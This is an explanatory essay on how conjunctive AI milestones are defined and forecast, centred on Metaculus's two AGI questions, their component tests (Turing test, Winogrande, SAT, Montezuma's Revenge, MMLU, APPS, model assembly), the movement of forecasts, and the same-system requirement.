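# Defining and forecasting AI milestones that require several capabilities at once

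## What a conjunctive AI milestone is

In January 2020, Metaculus, a public website where anyone can forecast future events, opened the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its early wording required a single software system to pass a Turing test (a conversation good enough to be taken for a human's), a set of language puzzles and the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and also to learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question would stay open if a system met only three of these four requirements.

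A conjunctive milestone is an event that counts as having happened only when every one of several conditions holds. Many forecasts about advanced AI use milestones of this kind. People want to know when machines will match humans in all areas, but nobody can measure that directly, so forecasters replace the idea with conditions that someone can check. This replacement is called an operationalisation, and a test that stands in for a capability that can't be measured directly is called a proxy.

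More exactly, take n conditions, C1 to Cn, and a date t. Write Ci(t) for the event that condition i has come true by t. The milestone M has happened by t if and only if all of them have:

M(t) = C1(t) and C2(t) and … and Cn(t)

Each condition in a conjunctive milestone is called a component. The milestone cannot be more likely than its least likely component, because it requires every component to come true. It also cannot arrive before its slowest component. Suppose a milestone has three components, which come true in 2027, 2029 and 2034. The milestone then arrives in 2034 at the earliest, and faster progress on the first two components would not bring that date forward.

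The milestone may be reached even later if it has a same-system clause, which requires one AI system to meet all the components. Three different systems could hold the three records for years before anyone builds one system that holds them all.

### Four other kinds of target

If any one of several conditions is enough, the target instead arrives with the fastest component, which is in 2027 in the illustration above. Adding a condition then raises the event's probability or leaves it unchanged.

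The term "transformative AI" began as a target of this kind. It comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, which needed a description of the technology that its AI grants were about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gave a rough definition: AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed one, which anything fitting one or more of three descriptions would satisfy:

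- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks which in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, unaided and at roughly human cost.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

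Karnofsky deliberately made the term inclusive because he thought AI could change the world while lacking many human abilities. His forecast, a chance of at least 10% within 20 years, relied on there being many possible paths. He conceded that the detailed definition was far from precise and that neither it nor the short one strictly implied the other. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work.

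A target of at least k conditions out of n falls between "all" and "any." Requiring two out of three would put the illustrative milestone in 2029. Definitions that use the word "most" work roughly like this. Karnofsky quotes one from an earlier survey, which describes a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Nobody has listed the professions, so n is vague, but a machine that fails at some of them can still qualify.

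A total score is an even looser standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a scheme that divides human cognition into ten domains and gives an AI system one overall percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Such a total is a compensatory score, since strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 even though, according to the review, systems of that generation had critical deficits in long-term memory.

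Finally, a milestone can be defined as an announcement. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare's page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows a contract from the American exchange Kalshi. The contract resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained artificial general intelligence (AGI). It requires no test and lets OpenAI decide what "AGI" means. The company might announce early for commercial reasons, or reach the capability without announcing it. The early Metaculus question also accepted a credible statement from a system's developers, but as evidence that the system could meet the four conditions.

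### Why forecasters split a vague target, and what the split costs

The first reason is checkability. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what "decline" meant. The guidelines suggest replacing it with a series of narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

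That remedy produces several forecasts. A conjunctive milestone then combines the narrower conditions into one event. This gives people a single date to argue about and compare over time, but the date alone doesn't show which component is delaying the milestone.

The second reason is that a list of unlike tests is harder to pass with narrow systems than a single test is. Engineers can often build a machine for one particular test, and narrow AI was already handling speech recognition and translation by 2020, according to the background to the Metaculus question. The question also specifies that the system should not be "cobbled together" from sub-systems specialised for each task. A typical college-educated person could easily complete each task, so much of the intended difficulty lay in getting one system to do them all.

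Each added component is another way for the milestone to go unmet, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. If no laboratory runs one of the required tests, the forecasting question can stay open no matter how capable AI systems become.

People can also disagree about whether a component has been met. For example, they may dispute what counts as passing a Turing test "reliably", or as a "robust" version of a language test. A vague term like this doesn't matter while another component is clearly unmet, because that alone means the milestone hasn't been reached. Once all the other components are met, the outcome can depend on how the term is interpreted. The early Metaculus wording left contested cases to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chose.

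### Forecasting questions, platforms and markets

A forecasting question consists of an event and its resolution criteria, the written rules on which facts settle the question and how. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to be scored by them, so two careful readers should understand them the same way. When the criteria don't clearly settle a question, Metaculus annuls it, which cancels the question without scoring anyone. Since April 2023 Metaculus has distinguished annulment from an "ambiguous" resolution, which it uses when the facts themselves are unclear. In an annulled question the facts are clear enough, but the question's wording does not cover them or events have overturned one of its assumptions.

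Some questions have a yes-or-no answer, while others have a date, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible dates. On 31 August 2025, the general-AI question, by then titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), had 1,674 forecasters and a community median of 19 April 2027. This means the community thought the event was as likely to happen before that day as to happen after it or never. The quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the probability, were 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030. The later half of the forecast was therefore much more spread out than the earlier half, with 2.3% of the probability beyond the year 2200. Forecasters revise such figures continually, and a median quoted without its quartiles leaves out most of this spread.

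A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give a system a 30% chance of mastering the video game, but 60% after learning that it had passed the other three tests. Metaculus collects such forecasts through "conditional pairs", in which people forecast one question twice, first supposing that a second question resolves Yes and then that it resolves No. When the second question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecasts made under the condition that turned out to be false. Conditional probabilities matter for conjunctive milestones because success on one component is often a sign that success on another is near, and the joint probability, the chance that all the components are achieved, depends on how strong that link is.

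Metaculus is a forecasting platform that collects people's probability estimates and combines them, giving recent forecasts more weight. In a prediction market, people trade instead of submitting probabilities. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article for the technology news site The Information, describes Polymarket and Kalshi as sites that offer derivatives for wagering on events, and reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

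A simple contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 44 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to profit by buying, and one who puts it at 30% expects to profit by selling. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so people read it as a probability. In early April 2026, Solflare showed the OpenAI contract at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The difference between the last two prices implies an 18% chance of an announcement in 2028 or 2029. Because the last price is below 50%, the implied median date is after 2029, if the announcement comes at all.

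The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported reading a prediction market's price as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and showed that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. The gap depends mainly on how risk-averse the traders are and how much their beliefs differ. Sarma and colleagues point out that markets on distant events have further problems, because a bettor's money stays locked up until the question resolves and a rich trader can move the price where few others are trading.

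### Different targets, different dates

"AGI" has no agreed definition, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. The last column of the table groups them by the kinds of target described earlier. The grouping is rough because few of the definitions list all their conditions.

| Definition | What must be true | Kind of target |
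|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level | At least k of n |
| High-level machine intelligence, in an older survey's wording | AI carries out most human professions as well as a typical human | At least k of n |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nearly conjunctive |
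| Cognitive capability equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains | Total score |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | AI forms and pursues complex goals in many domains without humans specifying the methods | One broad condition |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI automates all or nearly all of AI research and development | Nearly conjunctive |
| Scientific research automation | AI does novel research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment | Conjunctive across the stages |
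| Transformative AI | AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Any one of several, in Karnofsky's detailed version |

The review also separates three stages that forecasts often treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may spread much faster, but the distinction still matters, because a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

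In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. In their review, Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment. That explanation is doubtful, because the survey defined full automation as the point at which every occupation *could* be fully automated, whether or not employers went ahead. The two definitions are similar, so much of the gap probably reflects how people respond to different wordings.

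The review itself shows how easily targets slide. Its summary describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, while a later chapter attaches the looser "most human professions" wording to the same survey's figures. "Every" makes a conjunctive milestone and "most" does not. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, as Sarma and colleagues disclose, and human researchers checked it.)

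Platforms and markets tend to give earlier dates than the expert surveys. Sarma and colleagues put the Metaculus community's early-2026 forecast for AGI at about 2033, and suggest that checkable criteria narrow the target and so make it easier to reach. Adding a component to a milestone can only delay it or leave its date unchanged, but replacing a broad ability with a proxy such as an exam can bring the date forward, since a machine may pass the exam long before it has the ability the exam stands for. According to the review, the effect of using proxies is larger.

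Better definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether scaling up today's methods will be enough to reach general intelligence, how fast the economy would absorb such systems, and how quickly AI would keep improving after matching humans. The dispute about absorption matters mainly for milestones that include deployment or social change, and hardly at all for those made up only of tests that one system must pass.

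## Choosing the tests: two Metaculus questions on general AI

Since August 2020, Metaculus has had two questions open on the arrival of general AI. Question 3479, from January 2020, now covers the first "weakly general" system. Question 5121 covers the first "general" system and sets harder tests. Each has four components and a same-system clause. People who quote Metaculus' date for AGI usually mean the forecast from one of these two questions.

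The weak question's tasks are all easy for a college-educated person, but the harder question's tasks need only be possible for at least some humans, according to the February 2026 copy of its criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

| Question | Test | Pass mark | Ability it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes reliably | Open-ended conversation |
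| Weakly general | A robust Winograd test, such as Winogrande | 90% | Common sense in reading |
| Weakly general | SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 75th percentile of that year's students | School-level reasoning |
| Weakly general | *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the screen and standard controls | All 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Learning something new by exploring |
| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | One convincing demonstration | Conversation under hard questioning |
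| General | Assembly of a 1:8 model Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions | One satisfactory demonstration | General robotic skill |
| General | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 90% on average; originally also 75% in every subject | Expert knowledge in many fields |
| General | Interview-level programming problems from the APPS collection | 90% solved at the first attempt | Writing working software |

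The last column is partly inference, because Metaculus explains few of the choices. In 2020, different branches of AI research worked on these tasks, and a program that did well at one usually couldn't attempt the others.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, claimed on the social network X that AI had met three of the weak question's four components. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test and GPT-4 had scored high enough on the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. But the same-system clause requires one system to meet all the components, and these are three different models. His claim is also stronger for some components than for others.

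### The Turing tests

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a May 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the finals. Four judges questioned four chatbots and four people over four rounds. In each round, each judge had 25 minutes to question one chatbot and one person by instant message, so each chatbot went through 100 minutes of questioning in total. A chatbot that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal, but no chatbot ever won it.

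Chance plays a large part under that rule, as noted in the post. If a chatbot imitated people so perfectly that each judge could only guess, it would have an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling at least two of the four judges and winning the medal. The weak question requires a system to pass "reliably" but doesn't specify the number of contests.

The post mainly argues that this component is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Every candidate in an exam gets the same questions, whereas a judge who finds a weak point can keep probing it. In the author's experience, an unpractised judge could usually spot a chatbot of that time within two minutes. The post also discusses a problem Steve Worswick described after his chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018. A program can give itself away by knowing too much, such as the exact population of Norway, which few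 people can state. The author guessed that careful prompting or some further training would fix this, but that a chatbot with neither would fail.

Metaculus' administrators also consider the criterion demanding. They noted that Loebner judges had put Winograd questions to the chatbots, and concluded that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. Nobody can now settle the matter by entering a chatbot for the prize, because the organisers gave up the contest after holding it without judges in 2019. A small Metaculus question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". Annulment would arguably have fitted Metaculus' rules better, since the facts were clear enough and the prize had ceased to exist.

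*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, is the best-known evidence that a chatbot can pass. In each game an interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The 284 participants, undergraduates and paid online workers, played 1,023 games.

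Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 two sets of instructions. One only explained the game, and the other also told the model to play a character, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the character, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they chose the real person. They chose Llama in 56%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Without the character, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was mistaken for the human in 23% of its games, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o, without the character, in 21%.

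These results support the LessWrong guess that the models already had the ability and needed instructions to stop sounding like an AI. A chatbot with a 73% success rate would fool at least two of four independent judges about 94% of the time. But nobody knows whether it would do as well in a Loebner final, because the conversations in the study were a fifth as long as a Loebner round and the judges were not experts in catching machines. Mollick's claim therefore holds for a short, casual Turing test but is unproven for the one the administrators describe.

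The harder question leaves less to interpretation. Its test lasts two hours, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and expose the machine. One demonstration is enough if the administrators consider the test well designed. Forecasters expect an AI to pass such a test later than they expect one to reach the whole weak milestone. In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a separate question by the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, was May 2029, while the median for the weak milestone was October 2027.

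### Winograd sentences and SAT mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of the original set right, and researchers suspected that they were exploiting patterns of wording. A group at the Allen Institute for AI then built Winogrande, a set of about 44,000 problems filtered to remove many of those patterns. People score 94% on it. The Metaculus criterion requires a "robust" version because the original set may be solvable through such patterns.

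GPT-3 did not meet that version. In OpenAI's own 2020 results, it scored just below 90% on the original sentences and about 78% on Winogrande. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, and Google reported 90.9% for its PaLM 2 model later that spring. So Mollick was probably right that AI had met this component, but he credited the wrong model. It is less certain how much the score still proves, because many of the Winogrande problems have been on the web with their answers since 2019. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may have seen some of the questions before the test.

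The SAT component originally guarded against this by requiring that a qualifying system have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, although other mathematics problems were allowed. Later versions of the question omit the limit. Past papers and worked solutions are widely available online, so a company that trains on most of the public web would have struggled to show that it had kept to the limit.

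In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile. The Metaculus threshold is the 75th percentile, for which a score of 600 was enough in 2016. Blockchain.News describes the threshold as "75% SAT performance", which confuses a percentile with a percentage score. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions largely as text, adding images where needed, while Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the pages alone. Reading a printed page has since become routine for such models, and forecasters argue less about the SAT component than about any other.

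### *Montezuma's Revenge*

The tests include a college entrance exam and *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an explorer climbs ladders, collects keys and dodges skulls in an underground temple. The game is known for being hard for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The first points come only after a long series of correct moves, so a program that starts by acting at random almost never earns a reward to learn from.

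Researchers call this a hard-exploration problem. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) describes the game as one of the field's grand challenges. The best earlier algorithm averaged 11,347 points and completed the first level in only one of ten tries. The paper's algorithm, Go-Explore, records promising places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points without any built-in knowledge of the game.

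An AI had thus beaten the first level more than a year before Metaculus opened the weak question. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the earlier algorithm sometimes found all 24 rooms. The difficulty is the 100-hour limit. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, or 21.6 million in 100 hours. OpenAI's algorithm trained on about two billion frames, or over 9,000 hours of play. To meet the criterion, a system must therefore learn about 90 times as fast as that algorithm and also be able to hold a conversation.

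The weak question refers to an older question about this game alone, Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017), which is question 486. Forecasting on it closed on 16 August 2018, with a median of June 2019. Its page shows no result, and it is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2030. There is therefore no ruling from it on what counts as success at the game, and such a ruling would have been useful for the weak question.

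After Go-Explore, progress on the score stopped. Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* asked for the record in January 2022 among systems without built-in knowledge, and the answer was 43,800. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked the same about February 2023. Forecasters had given a median of 1.08 million, but the answer was 43,791. Apparently nobody had beaten the 2018 result, most likely because few people were still trying. Most researchers considered the game solved by Go-Explore, and adding a few thousand points would have done little for anyone's career.

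*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes one enthusiast's attempt to test a general model. The model was Operator, an OpenAI system from early 2025 that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The tester built a simple platform game with puzzles meant to resemble those in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and adapted it to Operator's poor vision. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. It then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving, and finished only after several hints.

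The tester concluded that AI now met the criterion as its author had intended. That is hard to accept, because the criterion specifies visual inputs and standard controls, which Operator could not handle even in a simplified game. There is better evidence from 2026. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and its Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Neither had special training for the game. Both games are long and require exploration and memory, and 50 hours is within the Metaculus limit.

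*Pokémon* lets the player take any amount of time over a move, though, while in *Montezuma's Revenge* a jump that comes a fraction of a second late is fatal. If a system chose an action 15 times a second, 100 hours of play would take 5.4 million decisions, about 48 times as many as Opus 4.7 needed for *Pokémon Red*. A system could finish in less than the full 100 hours, and because the criterion counts the equivalent of real-time play, a tester could pause the game between moves. The test would still be expensive, and few customers want to know the result.

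### The harder question's other tests

The model car is a Ferrari 312 T4 kit from De Agostini. It is the only component on either list that requires a physical body. To build it, a robot must follow instructions written for people, find the right small part among many and fit it without breaking anything. It has remained a good proxy because no amount of web text gives a robot the dexterity this takes.

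*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports two trials by Anthropic that show how fast general models are improving at controlling robots. In August 2025, the company gave people a four-legged robot and a set of tasks. Those who could use Claude were about twice as effective as those who could not, although the full set took them 181 minutes. Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks alone. By May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all the tasks but one in under ten minutes. The exception was moving a ball back into position, which is much easier than putting a screw into a miniature gearbox. The trials are therefore good evidence about control and planning but only weak evidence about assembly.

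MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the test of knowledge. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020, with about 16,000 four-option questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each field would average about 90%, so the Metaculus pass mark corresponded to expert level in every subject. OpenAI reported a score above 90% for its o1 model in 2024.

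Some of the exam's official answers are wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), rechecked thousands of questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions contain an error. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% had errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers. A system that knew every subject perfectly might therefore score only about 93.5%, barely above the 90% mark.

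Requiring a minimum score in every subject makes this much worse. Suppose that 30 of the 100 answers in one subject's key are wrong. A candidate who answers every question correctly scores 70% and fails a 75% floor, while a model that has memorised the faulty key scores 100%. Question 5121 originally had that floor, which made each of the 57 subjects a separate component, so the subject with the worst answer key could have prevented the whole milestone from being met. The February 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki requires only the 90% average. This is a compensatory score, so strong results in other subjects can make up for a weak one in virology. The change removed an obstacle that had little to do with intelligence, but forecasts made before and after it are about slightly different events.

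APPS, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a collection of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites. It has three difficulty levels, and "interview" is the middle one. A solution counts only if the program passes all of the problem's test cases, and the system gets one attempt. The best models of 2021 solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems. Current coding models are far better, so 90% may be within reach. But the problems and many of their solutions have been public for years, so it would be hard to tell whether a high score today reflected programming ability or memorization. Developers have also largely moved on to newer tests.

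### How the forecasts moved

Stored copies of Metaculus' pages show how both medians changed over time, although a copy's storage date is sometimes later than its text. The number of forecasters helps date the text, since it tends to rise. The median for the weak question was 12 November 2027 when 1,516 people had forecast it, probably in 2024 or earlier. At some earlier point, when traders opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the play-money site Manifold, the median was 18 October 2025. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was 4 April 2030 in a copy stored in February 2025.

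| Copy | Weakly general AI: median (middle half of the forecast) | General AI: median (middle half of the forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before December 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 to Mar 2032) | 31 Jul 2032 |
| Metaculus, 22 December 2024 | 30 May 2027 (Oct 2025 to Jan 2031) | |
| Metaculus, February 2025 or earlier | | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | |
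| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to Jun 2030) | |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| Longterm Wiki, 26 February 2026 | | Apr 2033 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 |
| Metaculus, probably autumn 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

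The date of the last copy is uncertain, but the weak question had 682 comments by then, compared with 617 in June. Both questions were still open.

From August 2025 to July 2026, the weak question's median date moved 16 months later. Only 11 months had passed, so the forecast wait grew by about five months, even though models improved a great deal over that period. The median date then shifted earlier by almost a year.

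### Why the weak question's date slipped

Much of the slip comes from time passing without the event, which rules out the earliest dates in a forecast. On 31 August 2025, the community gave a 25% chance that the event would happen before 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance that it would happen before 19 April 2027. If the probability between those two dates was spread evenly, the chance of it happening before 26 July 2026 was about 36%. The question was still open on that day, so only the remaining 64% was still possible. The new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 68% (36% plus half of 64%), somewhere around the spring or summer of 2029.

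So if forecasters had learned nothing in those 11 months except that the milestone had not arrived, their median should have moved to 2029, but it moved only to August 2028. By this measure the community became more optimistic even though its median got later. The calculation is rough, because it treats the community as one forecaster, and some of the early probability must have come from people who had stopped updating. But the result also fits the forecasts on the other question. In October 2025 three-quarters of the probability for general AI lay after October 2028, so little of it was on early dates that could pass without the milestone arriving. By the following June that question's median had moved four months earlier, while the weak question's median had moved eight months later. A general loss of confidence in AI would have moved both medians in the same direction.

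Another explanation is that one unmet component, the Atari game, is delaying the whole milestone. Mollick's claim implies this, and a trader on Manifold's market bet against 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a "unified" system. Forecasts for the game suggest otherwise. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) concerns learning the game in under 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time the weak question allows. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026. Its 62 forecasters may not have been paying attention, but if they were, the game did not keep the weak question's median in late 2027, and the Turing test is the more likely obstacle.

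AI systems may also be able to pass already, with nobody having a reason to check. The stalled Atari record and the end of the Loebner Prize both support this. The only direct attempt described above came from one person with a home-made game. Developers could easily settle the question with a credible statement. None has done so, but this is weak evidence about what the systems can do, because a company gains almost nothing from announcing that its model can play a 1984 video game. Forecasters who believe this should expect the date to keep slipping until somebody checks.

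There is less evidence that forecasters began to read the rules more closely. The Operator experiment's write-up mistakenly lists a two-hour Turing test among the weak question's requirements, when that test belongs to the harder question. The leading "key factors" that Metaculus displayed beside the weak question in October 2025 included a war over Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips, and none concerned a particular test. Some critics of both questions suspect that people are forecasting their own idea of AGI rather than the written criteria.

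The missing incentive alone does not easily explain the reversal in late 2026, because nothing suggests that interest in Atari games or chatbot contests had returned. Over the same months, the median date for general AI moved almost two years earlier, although that question requires neither the Atari game nor the Loebner test. Forecasters were probably responding to progress in AI as a whole. In the latest copy, a quarter of the weak question's probability lies before 23 September 2026. That is so close to the date of the copy that the forecasters who gave these early dates had either stopped updating or believed that existing systems could already pass.

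## One system or several: what must be shown together

Mollick credited three different models with three components of the weak question. If he is right, each of those tests has a system that passes it. A same-system clause requires a single system that passes every test. The table below uses invented results to illustrate a case where each test has a system that passes it but no system passes them all.

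| Illustration | Conversation | Pronoun puzzles | Exam | Video game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| System B | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| System C | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Each of the four tests in the table has a pass from at least one system, but no single system has passed all four. The milestone has therefore been reached only if its definition allows different systems to pass different tests.

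The clause can also delay the date. Write t(s, i) for the date on which system s first passes test i, and treat it as infinite if that never happens. The milestone then arrives on one of these dates:

Without the clause: max over tests i of (min over systems s of t(s, i))

With the clause: min over systems s of (max over tests i of t(s, i))

A milestone that requires one system to pass all the tests can't be reached before one that allows different systems to pass different tests, because a system that has passed all the tests has passed each of them. The gap between the two dates is the time it takes to combine the separate abilities in one system.

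### What "unified" excludes

Both Metaculus questions require a "single unified software system"; Manifold's copy of the harder question repeats the phrase. For the weak question, Metaculus explains that the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the video game. Metaculus intends this to exclude a program that just switches between a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player depending on the task, not to add a test of introspection. Such a program might pass all four tests, but its chatbot would have no information about what its game player was doing.

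The requirement works less well against fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A developer could fine-tune one large language model on SAT questions, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, would then handle all three tasks, with no separate game-playing part. The model could also discuss its exam answers and its progress in the game. It would meet the requirement as written without necessarily being good at anything else, and the extra training might make it worse at unrelated tasks.

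It is hard to drill a model for the Turing test, because the judges can ask about anything. A model that survives long questioning by informed judges must have broad abilities, whatever else its developer trained it on. The objection still weakens the other three components as evidence of generality. Metaculus does ask for "a single system applicable to many problems", which can fairly be read as excluding a model drilled on a short list, but its criteria name no further problems on which to check this. On the play-money site Manifold, a handful of traders in the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the harder question resolving with a system that the market's author would not call AGI.

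Hidden tests offer more protection. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark of 135 small games and keeps 110 of them private. Developers can't train on the private games, but they can still generate thousands of similar ones to train on. ARC Prize therefore limits its official scores to systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. Outsiders have no sure way to verify that a system meets this condition.

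### Hard cases

A product sold under one name may contain several models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, automatically handed certain requests about hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its successor, Fable 5.1, does something similar. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks that require software tools, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of 324 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The substitute model did some or all of the work in 11 of those trials. Even if all 11 succeeded only because of the substitute, counting them as failures would give a score of 74.4%.

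Treating this product as one system does little harm, because the second model is weaker and takes over for safety reasons. It would do more harm if the product sent each test to a specialist model, because the word "unified" was meant to exclude that kind of program. A tester could distinguish the two cases by switching off the other models and running the test again.

Four copies of one model, each fine-tuned for a different test, have different weights and should count as four systems even if they share a name. Changing the instructions alters a system less. GPT-4.5 did well in Jones and Bergen's Turing test only when told to play a character, but its weights stayed the same, and a tester could give a person the same instructions. It seems reasonable to let the instructions vary between tests but not the weights.

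Outsiders can't easily check that the weights have stayed the same, because they usually reach a model through its developer's servers. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on several days. Google offered no dated version of the model, so the weights may have changed between tests.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only users vetted by Anthropic have direct access to Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. The difference is only about twice its standard error, so some of it may be chance. Fable's safeguards probably account for much of the rest, since some of the tasks involve computational biology. If a milestone required 60%, for example, Mythos would pass and Fable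 would fail. A milestone therefore has to specify whether it is about what the model can do, for which the Mythos score is the better guide, or what the public can get from it, for which the Fable score is better.

An unreleased model can also count under the early wording of the weak question, because a credible statement from its developers is enough. Metaculus dated the milestone from the first talk, paper or press release that publicly described the system and its capabilities. A company could therefore settle the question before any outsider had used the model, but a model it kept secret would not count.

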